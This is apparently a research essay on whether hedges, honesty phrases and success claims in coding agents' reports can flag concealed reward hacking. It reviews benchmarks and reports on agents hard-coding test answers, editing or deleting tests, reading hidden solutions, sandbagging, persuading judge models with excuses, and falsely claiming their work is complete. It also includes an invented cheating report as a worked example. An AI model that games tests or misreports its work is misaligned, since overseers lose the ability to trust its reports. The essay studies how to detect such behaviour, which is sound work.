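The nearest thing to a test is a study of company executives. Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, started from 29,663 transcripts of calls in which US companies discussed their quarterly results with investors. They labeled a call deceptive if the company later had to make a serious correction to those results, such as one involving an accounting irregularity. They then used word counts from the chief executive and the chief financial officer to predict the labels. On calls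 they had not used to build the models, the predictions were 6% to 16% better than random guessing.

One of their categories, "extreme positive emotions", includes "genuinely", "truly", "in truth" and words beginning with "sincer-". Deceptive chief executives used significantly more words from this category, but deceptive chief financial officers did not. The category also includes "great", "strong", "success" and "fantastic", which executives often use to describe their results. The finding may therefore reflect exaggerated enthusiasm rather than claims of sincerity.

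The result was clearer for references to common knowledge, such as "you know" and "everybody knows", which both CEOs and CFOs made more often in deceptive calls. Larcker and Zakolyukina had expected this because speakers can use such phrases to borrow credibility from the audience. In the same testimony, Skilling added "as everybody remembers" to his account of the meeting. This is only an analogy, but a speaker can use either that phrase or an honesty assertion to seek acceptance of a claim without giving evidence for it. Larcker and Zakolyukina also predicted more tentative words and fewer certainty words in deceptive calls, but neither is among the main differences they report.

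The calls resemble agent transcripts in that each label applies to a whole call, and most sentences in a deceptive call may be true. But the labels rest on the assumption that executives knew their accounts were wrong, even though a correction proves only that the figures were wrong.

*To Be Honest* (Edwards and Fasulo, 2006), a study of household telephone calls and police interrogations, supports a different explanation of honesty phrases. It found that speakers often put phrases such as "to be honest" and "honest to God" before an answer that the question was not meant to get. If a friend asks whether you are coming on Saturday, you can simply say "yes", but you might refuse with "to be honest, I'd rather stay at home". The phrase can also excuse a failure to answer, as in "to be honest, I don't know", or present a judgment as the speaker's own.

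According to Edwards and Fasulo, speakers in all these cases use the phrase to signal that they are not saying the conventional or self-serving thing listeners could otherwise expect. Seliger similarly describes such phrases as a polite warning that the listener won't like what comes next.

On this account, people should use honesty phrases more often when they have more unwelcome news to deliver. People tell many lies to avoid delivering such news, so the phrases could even be rarer in lies than in truths. But a guilty suspect might still say "to be honest, I can't remember", just as an innocent one who has really forgotten might. Edwards and Fasulo studied what the phrases do in conversation, not how often liars use them, so their work can't settle whether the phrases are more common in lies or in truths.

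### Predictions for an agent's report

The human studies give no reason to expect more hedges in reports where an agent conceals a violation. If anything, they suggest slightly fewer, and the palindrome task shows how this could happen. An agent that leaves the contradictory test failing has to explain why, and may write that the test "appears" to be wrong, while an agent that conceals a special case can write that all tests pass.

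But the reason for the difference in people may not apply to agents. People's doubts in these studies are often about their memories, whereas an agent has a record of its actions in the transcript. Its doubts are more likely to come from a difficult or badly specified task, and such tasks may also lead to more cheating. A test of hedges should therefore allow for them being either more or less common when agents cheat.

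Exclusive words are a slightly better candidate, because "but" and "except" are natural ways to introduce a limitation. They were less common in lies (d = −0.24), so a flag that treated their absence as suspicious would have an AUROC of 0.57. But Hauch found almost no difference in the two studies where people communicated by computer. Such a flag would also catch many honest reports of simple tasks that went well, because they have no limitations to mention. For boosters, the evidence is consistent with at most a small increase when violations are concealed.

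Deception research doesn't show whether honesty assertions are more common in lies or in truthful statements. Conversation research links these phrases to unwelcome news, which suggests that they accompany admissions. If that holds for agents, honesty assertions should be more common in reports that disclose a problem than in reports that conceal one, and a flag based on "honest caveat" would mostly find problems that the agent had already disclosed in the same sentence.

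## Turning the cues into markers to count in a transcript

To test these predictions, researchers should settle on a list of markers and rules for counting them before they know which runs were violations. Otherwise they can adjust the list until it fits those runs. Luke thought this kind of freedom had inflated the estimates for human cues.

### Four families of markers

Honesty assertions, hedges and boosters come from the human cues and the complaints about Claude. A fourth family, claims of success or legitimacy, has no close counterpart in research on lying, but an agent that conceals a violation will usually make such a claim.

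| Family | Sample entries |
|---|---|
| Honesty assertions | to be honest, honestly, frankly, honest caveat, genuine caveat |
| Hedges | seem-, appear-, might, could, may, perhaps, possibly, maybe, probably, likely, unclear, uncertain |
| Boosters | clearly, obviously, definitely, certainly, undoubtedly, unquestionably, absolutely |
| Claims of success or legitimacy | done, all tests pass, all clean, all tasks complete, matches the specification, without changing the tests |

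A hyphen stands for any ending, so "seem-" covers "seems" and "seemingly". The hedges and boosters are the complete lists that van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* to measure how confident models sounded when they judged personal dilemmas from Reddit. The lists are short because the researchers dropped words that served other purposes in their texts. For example, they read 200 randomly chosen uses of "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", and found that none expressed uncertainty. They also left out "would" and "should", which in moral advice tend to express obligation or a hypothetical.

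Agents' reports need different exclusions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tested a plugin only against a simulated client, then wrote that it "should start normally". The plugin hung when the user tried it. Here "should" weakens a claim of success, so it counts as a hedge, but "appears" often just gives a location, as in "the error appears in the log". The best way to decide whether to count a doubtful word is to read a sample of its matches, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did.

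The study by Yang and colleagues is also a good source of success claims. It covers 339 statements from coding agents' reports that the agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. Records showed that each statement was false or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, for example by writing "All changes are in place" or "All tasks complete". Some of these agents had made real progress. One that wrote "Done" had passed 225 tests but had pushed its changes to the wrong repository.

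However, the study doesn't report how often the same phrases occur in accurate reports, and "done" must be common in those too. A claim of success is suspicious only if the agent's actions contradict it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Most reports on these runs either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files.

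### Matching rules

Before counting, the program should remove code, tool output and quotations. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept quotations because their material contained few of them, but coding agents often quote error messages and the user's instructions. If an agent repeats the user's phrase "this might be slow", the program should not count "might" as the agent's own hedge.

The program should ignore capitalization and match whole words only, so that "may" doesn't match the start of "maybe". It should look for the longest phrases first and count each stretch of text once. "Honest caveat" then counts as one honesty assertion, even if "honest" is also on the list.

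Negation needs its own rule, because "not clearly" expresses the opposite of "clearly". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ignored a marker if "not", "no", "never", "neither", "nor" or a contraction ending in "n't" occurred among the three words before it. This rule is simple and mostly sensible, but it would wrongly drop the booster in "with no failures, this clearly works", where "no" applies to "failures". It would also drop "likely" from "this isn't likely to fail", where it is still a hedge. For success claims, the qualification often comes afterwards, as in "all tests pass except the fifth", so the program should check the words that follow too.

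Longer phrases are harder to count. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their list only partly captures phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but", and that it treats every use of an ambiguous word the same way. Adding common phrases to the list helps, but nobody can anticipate them all.

### Learning each model's vocabulary

A fixed list also misses expressions that one model favours and others rarely use. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked GPT-5 mini to write answers expressing various levels of confidence. Only 67.5% of the English expressions contained a term from the linguist Ken Hyland's standard 1998 list of hedges. The list's true miss rate is lower than this suggests, because some expressions conveyed high confidence and needed no hedge.

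Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, present a way to build a separate dictionary for each model and use it to predict, from the words in the model's reasoning, whether its answer is correct. They first asked four models, five times each, to list words that people use when uncertain and words that people use when checking an answer. They kept the words that most models produced consistently, then selected the ten most typical of each kind. The hedging words included "possibly", "presumably" and "apparently", and the checking words included "recheck" and "verifying".

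The researchers then collected 90 pieces of reasoning from the model under study, without needing to know which answers were right. They extracted every phrase of one to three words that occurred in at least nine of them. An embedding model, which represents meanings as lists of numbers, measured how similar each phrase g was to the two sets of starting words:

Δ(g) = similarity to checking words − similarity to hedging words

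Phrases with a clearly positive Δ entered the model's checking dictionary, those with a clearly negative Δ entered its hedging dictionary, and the program discarded the rest. Finally, the program counted the hedges (h) and checking phrases (v) in each new piece of reasoning and calculated the hedge-to-verify ratio:

HVR = h/(v + 1)

The score is the number of hedges divided by the number of checking phrases plus one, which avoids division by zero. The idea is that doubt matters less if the model has done something about it. Reasoning with six hedges and two checking phrases scores 2, while reasoning with six hedges and five checking phrases scores 1.

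Across seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, the ratio separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.75. Combining it with the model's stated confidence raised the average to 0.79. The learned dictionaries mattered most for models that return only a summary of their reasoning. The ratio's AUROC for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one question set fell from 0.83 to 0.70 with the starting words alone.

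The method involves more human judgment than its description as unsupervised suggests. Pandey and colleagues chose the cutoffs for Δ separately for each model by looking at which phrases each cutoff let in. When they scaled the cutoffs up or down by as much as half, the AUROC of the ratio alone varied by about 0.13. They also warn that a model could distort the score by writing checking phrases without checking anything.

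Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a language model assess whether models reasoning about the Reddit dilemmas really tested their conclusions. QwQ-32B did some form of checking in 86% of cases, but only 14% contained checking that could have changed the verdict. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 85% and 50%. An agent's tool calls offer a better measure of checking, because they show whether a test run followed "let me verify".

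The same procedure could extend the other families. Starting from "to be honest" and "honest caveat", it might show that a particular model more often writes "genuine caveat" or a phrase nobody had thought of. Pandey and colleagues did not try this, and honesty assertions may be too rare to appear in nine of 90 texts. Final reports from ordinary coding tasks would be the natural place to look, as long as none of them are also used in the test.

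### Reasoning and final reports

The program should count markers in the reasoning and the final report separately, because the report addresses a user, while the reasoning mainly helps the model decide what to do next. Separate counts also help distinguish the cover, admission and habit readings of an honesty assertion, which predict different patterns across the two.

Models differ in how much their wording changes between their reasoning and the explanations they then give. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the use of certainty words differed by 34% for DeepSeek R1 and 31% for QwQ-32B, but by only 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the data of Pandey and colleagues, 35% of reasoning summaries contained no hedges, compared with 18% of full reasoning texts. The summaries came from different models than the full texts, so shortening may not be the only cause, but the gap is a good reason not to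 compare rates between the two formats.

Some words that sound like doubt are poor markers of doubt in a model's reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied when three models settle on an answer to problems in mathematics, logic and science. They cut off the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. The model's confidence in its eventual answer usually jumped at a single sentence, often well before the end of the reasoning. One model, Gemma 4, typically reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning.

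The text after that point had much less influence on the answer. On competition mathematics problems, the researchers changed 20% of the numbers in the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model kept its answer in 95% of cases when the changes came after the jump, but in only 61% when they came before it. Yet "wait" and "but" were among the most common sentence openers both before and after the jump, and no marker of deliberation shifted consistently in all three models.

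A "wait" in an agent's reasoning therefore doesn't show that the agent is still undecided, so the word should not be on the hedge list. Scalena and colleagues looked for it only in the first three words of a sentence, where it is most likely to signal reconsideration, so counting unrelated uses of the word doesn't explain the result. But they did not study agents, which make many decisions in a run and may not commit at a single moment.

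### Adjusting for length and habit

Longer texts contain more markers of every kind, so the program should report each count as a rate per 100 words. Rates from short texts are unstable, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded explanations of fewer than 20 words. For rare phrases such as honesty assertions, it may be better to record only whether a report contains one, then compare reports of similar length.

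The rate also needs to be compared with the model's habits. A model that writes "honest caveat" in every second report has said little by writing it again. The adjustment is the same standardization that Pandey and colleagues use for their ratio:

z = (rate in this text − model's usual rate) / standard deviation of its usual rates

A marker's usual rate should come from tasks that offer no reason or opportunity to cheat, and from the same model version and part of the transcript. These tasks should otherwise resemble the ones under test. If they are much easier, the model will have fewer problems to mention, and its caveats on hard tasks will look abnormal even when it behaves well.

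### Admissions and decoration

An honesty assertion can introduce an admission, as in "honest caveat: the fifth test still fails", or emphasize a claim, as in "this is honestly a clean solution". The distinction matters because admissions tend to be trustworthy. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared final reports with records of the work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a flag should not count admissions as signs of concealment.

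For each honesty assertion, a reader should therefore check whether the same sentence or the next one states a shortfall, such as a skipped requirement or a failing test. The reader should do this without knowing whether the run was a violation. A program could search for words such as "fails" or "skipped" instead, but Ozer and colleagues' keyword check for disclosures missed many of them. The reader should also note what the agent admits, since an agent can confess to something trivial and leave out the violation.

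### A worked example

Suppose an agent has cheated on the palindrome task by adding a special case for the Panama phrase. It sends this invented report, which is 60 words long:

> Done. The function now ignores spaces and punctuation, and all five tests pass. It clearly matches the specification. The Panama phrase now appears in a small compatibility table. Honest caveat: I haven't tested it on very long phrases, which might be slow. The final version isn't obviously faster than my first attempt, but it's honestly a much cleaner solution overall.

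The hedge list matches "appears" and "might", but a rule that ignores "appears in" removes "appears", which only gives the phrase's location. The booster list matches "clearly" and "obviously", but the negation filter drops "obviously" because it comes just after "isn't". The entry "all tests pass" matches only if the program allows an extra word or two in the middle of the phrase. The usual rates in the table are also invented, and their standard deviations are in brackets.

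| Family | Markers counted | Count | Per 100 words | Usual rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty assertions | honest caveat, honestly | 2 | 3.3 | 1.0 (1.5) | 1.6 |
| Hedges | might | 1 | 1.7 | 2.5 (1.5) | −0.6 |
| Boosters | clearly | 1 | 1.7 | 0.7 (1.0) | 1.0 |
| Claims of success or legitimacy | done, all five tests pass, matches the specification | 3 | 5.0 | 4.4 (2.0) | 0.3 |

The report contains two honesty assertions, more than usual, but neither concerns the violation. "Honest caveat" introduces an admission about speed, and "honestly" is part of a boast. The two most revealing parts of the report are the false claim that the function matches the specification and the mention of a "compatibility table". The program counts the claim but doesn't check whether it is true, and it doesn't count "compatibility table" because the phrase isn't on any of its lists.

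The example also shows that a single wrong match can move a score from below average to above average. If the program had wrongly kept "appears" as a hedge, the hedging rate would have doubled to 3.3 and its z would have risen from −0.6 to 0.6.

### Do models' hedges reflect doubt?

One objection to counting hedges is that models often produce them by default. Horn quotes a reply he got from Claude Opus 5.5: "the literal claim is wrong, but a weaker version of it is plausible". He says such language appears constantly, even when the right answer is simply yes or no, and suggests that training may have rewarded it. Horn offers no counts, but if he is right, hedges would reflect a model's training more than anything about a particular answer.

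SELFDOUBT provides the best evidence that hedges are linked to errors. Answers were correct 96% of the time when the reasoning contained no hedges, compared with about 80% overall. Length may explain part of this difference, because easy questions lead to short reasoning with fewer chances to hedge, and length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.70. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no hedges in 53% of its reasoning summaries, but Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always used at least one, so their absence was too rare to be useful for Gemini.

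Individual hedges are less informative. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models use each hedge at a consistent level of confidence, even if people would understand the word differently. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the new answers contradicted the sentence. They averaged this confidence over all sentences containing a given hedge.

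Within one set of questions, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Most models' rankings of their hedges looked similar across sets largely because unhedged sentences ranked as the most confident. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

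For a marker list, this means it's better to count all hedges equally than to treat "perhaps" as a sign of more doubt than "probably". The study doesn't show whether models hedge out of habit when they aren't prompted to, because the researchers told the models to hedge when uncertain.

Other signals of a model's confidence are more accurate than its wording. Terranova and colleagues compared four ways of measuring a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers matched its accuracy best, followed by its consistency over repeated attempts. Hedges came third, ahead of percentages the model stated. But users of commercial models often cannot see the probabilities, and repeating a long agent run many times is expensive.

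Training can make expressions of doubt more reliable. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for writing an "uncertain" marker when its reasoning was likely to go wrong, and penalized wrong answers without the marker most heavily. The share of wrong answers with the marker rose from 38% to 59% across six sets of factual questions, and accuracy improved. So a model's ordinary hedging can omit uncertainty that the model is able to express.

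So the evidence doesn't support dismissing all hedges as a verbal habit, at least in reasoning. But these studies measure doubt about whether an answer is correct, and an agent that cheats on the palindrome task may have no such doubt. In nearly all the hacks Ozer and Nti examined, the agent had recognized that the test contradicted the specification. Even a hedge count that measured doubt perfectly could have an AUROC near 0.5 for detecting violations.

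## Establishing which runs broke the rules

To test whether any of these markers predict violations, researchers first have to know which runs broke the rules. The easiest way is to have a language model, called a judge model, read each transcript and decide. But if the markers influence the judge's decisions, the test becomes circular.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs are violations, and 30% of reports contain "honest caveat" whether or not the agent cheated, so the phrase is useless as a flag. A judge biased against the phrase might still label as violations 80% of the true violations that contain it and 60% of those that don't, along with 15% of the honest runs that contain it and 5% of those that don't. The phrase would then appear in 43% of the runs the judge called violations and 27% of the rest, for an AUROC of 0.58. The judge's bias alone would make the phrase look as predictive as verbal–vocal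 uncertainty, one of the strongest human cues.

An agent's wording can also persuade a judge. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a task to make database code stop using outdated option names, with a faulty test that required an outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied the test and justified this as "backward compatibility". Claude Opus 4, acting as the judge, accepted the excuse. If such verdicts were used as labels, claims of legitimacy would look like signs of honest work.

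*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) cites results from Terminal Wrench, a collection of agent runs on tasks with exploitable flaws, that show how much judges can depend on wording. When judges could read the agent's messages, edited to remove references to hacking, they caught 62% of hacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. When they could see only commands and outputs, they caught 44%. Some of the difference probably came from legitimate use of the messages, because an explanation can show what a command was for. But a judge that relies on the explanation can't provide independent labels for testing the words in it.

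### Tests that contradict the specification

The most independent labels come from tasks that an agent cannot complete without breaking the rules. ImpossibleBench contains 103 contest problems and 349 bug fixes from real software projects, each in two versions. In one version, a language model changed the expected answer of a single test. For example, one problem is to count the numbers in a range that meet certain conditions. The right answer for one range is 2, but the altered test passes only if the answer is 3. In the other version, the model added a test that contradicts an existing one.

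Under the instructions, the agent must not modify the tests and must stop and explain if a test is wrong. Any pass is therefore a violation, so nobody needs to read the agent's report to identify one. The palindrome task in the criminological study by Ozer and colleagues works the same way.

The altered tests need checking, because a change might not create a real contradiction. For the bug fixes, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test on the known correct solution and on the unchanged program. They discarded a task if either passed, which removed 8.8% of the tasks with a changed answer and 3.4% of those with an added contradiction. The contest problems had no standard solutions, so a few passes there could be legitimate.

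This method catches any trick that makes the tests pass. Agents edited the tests, added special cases and built objects that evaluated as equal to whatever the test compared them with. Some counted how often the test had called a function, to return a different answer on the second call. The method misses failed attempts and violations unrelated to the tests.

Establishing which runs broke the rules also depends on clear instructions. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory contest problems fell from 92% to 1% when Zhong and colleagues tightened the prompt. The loosest prompt asked the agent to both follow the specification and pass all tests, which is impossible, so a pass under that prompt isn't clearly a violation.

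The main drawback for testing markers is that every honest run has a failing test to explain, so words such as "but" and "appears" might be more common in honest runs only because they accompany bad news. A fair test also needs tasks that an agent can complete honestly. Recent models also produce few honest runs to compare. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) found that four recent models cheated on 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench tasks.

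### Held-out tests and file checks

Most tasks in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) have an honest solution. *EvilGenie* gives agents 154 hard contest problems and hides 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. An agent that hard-codes answers to the visible tests should fail the hidden ones. A separate check detects any change to the test files.

Failing a hidden test doesn't prove that the agent cheated. Across three commercial coding agents, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers classified seven of them as reward hacks. Another three were heuristics, partial solutions that work for many inputs, for instance by always answering zero for large ones. The other four were honest errors. Three of those programs were too slow, and one overlooked an unusual case.

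Hidden tests also miss some bad solutions. Three of Claude's heuristics passed every visible and hidden test. Claude sometimes hard-coded a few answers and still failed other visible tests, so researchers who examine only successful runs would miss those hacks. The file check raises some false alarms. Gemini deleted the testing script several times after its correct solution had passed, which Gabor and colleagues attribute to its being trained to clean up after itself.

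The same idea works for data analysis. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in three prediction tasks. In one task, the same entities, such as users, appear in the training data and the public test data, so an agent can look up their past results instead of making predictions that generalize. The shortcut is useless on the hidden data, which contains new entities. On the two tasks that involve predicting a number, the typical increase in prediction error on hidden data was 1.005 for runs labeled as hacks and 0.012 for the rest. But the judges who labeled the runs had seen the hidden scores and the agent's summary. Researchers testing linguistic markers should label runs using the score gap, without the summary.

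### Records kept outside the transcript

Some violations produce correct output. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent downloaded the hidden answers from a public website and converted them to the required format. Another worked from the records it had been given. Both received the same reward, and no test of the output could distinguish the two runs, but a record of network access could.

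Roth and colleagues kept a simpler record. They added a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 tasks, and automatically logged every time the agent opened or changed these files. Every logged access is real, but agents may also have cheated in ways the log doesn't cover. A note in the folder describes the files but doesn't forbid reading them, so opening them breaks a stated rule only if the prompt contains one. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 60% of runs after a general warning not to exploit vulnerabilities, and in 16% when the prompt banned reading the folder.

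BenchShield covers more kinds of violation. It combines the agent's commands and file changes with records of what reached the grading program and where the score came from. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 144 runs. It classified 121 correctly and five incorrectly, and gave no verdict on 18 because evidence was missing or contradictory. It was therefore correct in 96% of the runs where it gave a verdict, and in 84% of all runs. Of the 60 runs that exploited a flaw, it detected 50, missed two and gave no verdict on eight.

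Records of the agent's actions can still miss a violation hidden in the submitted work. In one task, an agent had to write a program to plan a robot's movements. Its program also rewrote the physics model so that the robot's parts weighed almost nothing, which made nearly any movement possible. The program did this only when the grader ran it, after the agent had finished. BenchShield caught the violation by having a language model examine the submitted code and its revisions, without the rest of the transcript. The agent's wording can still influence this check, because the agent also writes the comments in its code.

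Some of these test runs would be unsuitable for counting markers because they contain no natural report. The exploits were replays of earlier runs, and 34 of the honest runs executed a ready-made solution. The collection that the replays came from is a better source. It contains 456 runs, 314 of them with reward hacking, and three people reviewed each run.

### Human reviewers

People can recognize a violation that nobody planned for, but phrases that make a judge model more likely to flag a run may affect them the same way. Agreement between people and models doesn't rule this out. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), two people agreed on 93% of 120 items, and judge models matched the human labels in 88% of comparisons. But the people read the same text as the judges, with the same instructions, so agreement would still have been high if a phrase had misled both.

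Human review is also slow, so researchers often limit it to suspicious cases. Gabor and colleagues reviewed 27 cases, mostly ones that an automatic method had flagged, and spot-checked some of the rest. If every automatic method missed a hack, the run would probably have counted as honest.

### Why judge models seem excellent in one study and useless in another

On ImpossibleBench, where every pass is a known violation, judges caught 86% to 89% of cheating on contest problems. On the multi-file bug fixes, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. On EvilGenie's clearly specified problems, GPT-5 missed no hacks and raised one false alarm. In BenchShield, Zheng and colleagues gave a model only the task, the transcript and the outcome, and it was right about 36% of the time.

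The BenchShield result comes from a small and probably very difficult sample. Zheng and colleagues describe it as 40 runs from 26 tasks, with and without reward hacking. The model missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. These percentages fit 40 runs of each kind better than 40 in total, since 62.5% of 20 (half of 40) is not a whole number.

The experiment accompanied the test on 144 runs. For that test, Zheng and colleagues chose 60 tasks where the task files alone could not show whether the agent had cheated. If the experiment's sample also came from these tasks, as seems likely, its result is weak evidence about ordinary transcripts. The model did worse than guessing, which would have been right about half the time, so the transcripts seem to have misled it, perhaps because honest agents working near exposed answers looked suspicious.

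EvilGenie's judges had a much easier task. They read the problem and the agent's final code, usually a short program in which a list of hard-coded answers is easy to spot. Gabor and colleagues evaluated them on 308 solutions, but these contained only about a dozen hacks, and only four were on clearly specified problems. A judge that misses half of all hacks would still catch all four about one time in 16. On the nine ambiguous problems, where the tests reject some valid answers, GPT-5 missed two hacks. Gabor and colleagues also reviewed mainly flagged solutions, which favoured the judges because most hacks that every method missed would have gone unnoticed.

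EvilGenie's approach has a major advantage for testing markers because its judges never saw the agent's report, so an honesty phrase there could not affect the label. Researchers can do the same elsewhere by giving a judge the specification, code and tool outputs without the agent's messages or code comments. The judge will probably miss more violations, as happened on Terminal Wrench, but its mistakes will depend less on the markers.

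### MALT and the problem of keyword searches

MALT is the largest collection that seems ready-made for this purpose. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, released it in October 2025. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks, and METR has made 7,179 of the transcripts public. The full collection includes only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, in which nobody had told the agent to misbehave.

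METR found these examples both by looking for unusual scores and by searching transcripts for words such as "cheating", "hack" and "exploit". People then reviewed every example, so the hacks are probably real, but the word search made hacks more likely to be found if the agent talked about what it was doing. Suppose that 20 of 100 transcripts with hacks contain a certain word, and that researchers find all 20 by searching for it but only a quarter of the other 80 by looking at scores. Half of the 40 transcripts they find will contain the word, compared with 20% of the full set. "Honest" isn't among the search terms that METR lists, but an agent that discusses its cheating may also be more likely to write "honest caveat", so honesty assertions could be overrepresented too.

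Reviewers confirmed that 1,014 of the honest runs were harmless, but another 8,229 are only presumed harmless. METR estimates that 6% of the presumed harmless runs are mislabeled, which would be about 490 runs. That is nearly five times the number of natural reward hacks, though not all of these errors necessarily involve reward hacking. A test of markers should therefore use only the reviewed runs, as METR did when it evaluated judges.

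MALT also has 1,505 prompted examples, but most are unsuitable for testing markers of reward hacking. They mainly show sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly, and all the sandbagging runs came from a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR told the agent to avoid getting caught, then used another model to remove mentions of these instructions from the reasoning. Differences in wording could therefore come from the instructions, the editing or Claude 3.7 Sonnet's usual style.

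This problem is serious in Terminal Wrench, whose agents were instructed to hack. A simple word-based classifier identified the hacks from the first two actions with an AUROC of about 0.97, because the instructions were still in the text. The dataset's creators also made a version in which they rewrote references to the instructions, but Belenky and colleagues' check still flagged 34% of those transcripts for mentioning them.

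*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) combines parts of MALT and ten other datasets. For each example, it records whether someone deliberately elicited the behaviour and whether the label came from a person, a judge model or a fixed rule. Researchers can therefore exclude elicited examples and judge-model labels, but the records don't show which of METR's examples came from the keyword search.

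### Violation, concealment and honest error

A test of linguistic markers needs separate labels for whether the agent broke a rule, whether it concealed the violation in its report, and whether it tried to follow the specification but failed, because even accurate labels can mislead if they combine different kinds of behaviour. The palindrome task shows how these three differ.

| What the agent did | What it reported | Violation | Concealment | Honest error |
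|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added a special case for the Panama phrase | All tests pass | Yes | Yes | No |
| Added the same special case | The special case breaks the specification, and the test needs correcting | Yes | No | No |
| Wrote a general function that overlooks some punctuation | The function matches the specification | No | No | Yes |
| Wrote a correct function and left the fifth test failing | The test contradicts the specification | No | No | No |

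In one of Roth and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read a file containing the full solution and offered to redo the task without it. If researchers group openly reported shortcuts like this one with concealed violations, a linguistic cue that detects only admissions could look useful even though it misses the concealed violations.

Counting honest errors as violations would distort the results for hedges in particular, because Pandey and colleagues found more hedging in reasoning that led to wrong answers. Hedges could then seem to indicate cheating when they only indicate difficulty. BAITBENCH carries this risk because its judges were told to count ordinary optimization as reward hacking if it happened to exploit the flaw in the data. In a separate analysis of its hacks, a judge found that most agents usually recognized the shortcut, but Kimi K2.5 showed no awareness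 of it in 16 of 34 runs.

Such judgments of awareness depend on what the agent wrote, so they can reintroduce the circularity. Actions are better evidence when they are clear enough. Code that checks for the exact Panama phrase is hard to explain as an accident, while a slow general algorithm looks like an honest attempt. Some cases will remain uncertain. In another of Roth and colleagues' runs, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that it had read a forbidden test file by accident, then used its contents. The log proves that Gemini read the file, but not that the first reading was deliberate.

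Labeling concealment requires reading the report, so the wording being tested as a cue can influence the label. To reduce this influence, one person can describe the violation from the code and logs, and a second can check only whether the report mentions it. Before the second person reads the report, a program should remove honesty phrases such as "honest caveat", along with hedges and boosters that aren't needed to understand the facts.

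### Checklist for a test set

- The instructions state the rule that a violation would break, and nobody has told the agent to cheat.
- Code, hidden tests or logs determine whether a run is a violation. Any person or model who helps to decide sees no reports, reasoning or code comments.
- Nobody has used words in the transcripts to choose which runs to include.
- Honest runs come from the same models and tasks as violations, with the same opportunities to cheat, and reviewers check both groups equally carefully.
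- Some tasks have an honest solution that passes every test.
- Violation, concealment and honest error have separate labels, and uncertain cases stay in the data with a label of their own.
- The reasoning and final reports are in the agent's original words, without later editing.

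## Testing whether the markers predict violations

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether honesty assertions predict verified violations. The closest evidence comes from Ozer and Nti, who looked for admissions and excuses in the transcripts of agents that had cheated. They did not look for hedges or phrases such as "honest caveat", but their results show how much a word count could miss.

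### What agents wrote when they cheated

In the experiment, every model attempted 20 tasks like the palindrome one, six times each, for a total of 120 runs per model. The prompt either put the agent under no pressure, described repeated failures, or threatened it with shutdown. Half of the prompts also warned that a human auditor would review every file change. Two judge models classified the 467 runs with cheating, and the figures below count only what both judges found.

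| Model | Runs with cheating, of 120 | Reasoning called it a hack or cheating | Report explained the conflict clearly | Report misrepresented the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 42% | 29% | 13% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 35% | 36% | 14% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 57% | 84% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 17% | 0% | 53% |

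The percentages are shares of each model's cheating runs. Across the five models that cheated, the agents nearly always recognized the conflict in their reasoning, but they called their own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating in only 34% of these runs. Searching the reasoning for such words would probably miss most violations, although 34% is a minimum because GPT-5.6 and Gemini return only summaries of their reasoning. The number of false alarms is unknown because the judges read only the runs with cheating. An agent that considers a special case and rejects it may well use the word "cheating" too.

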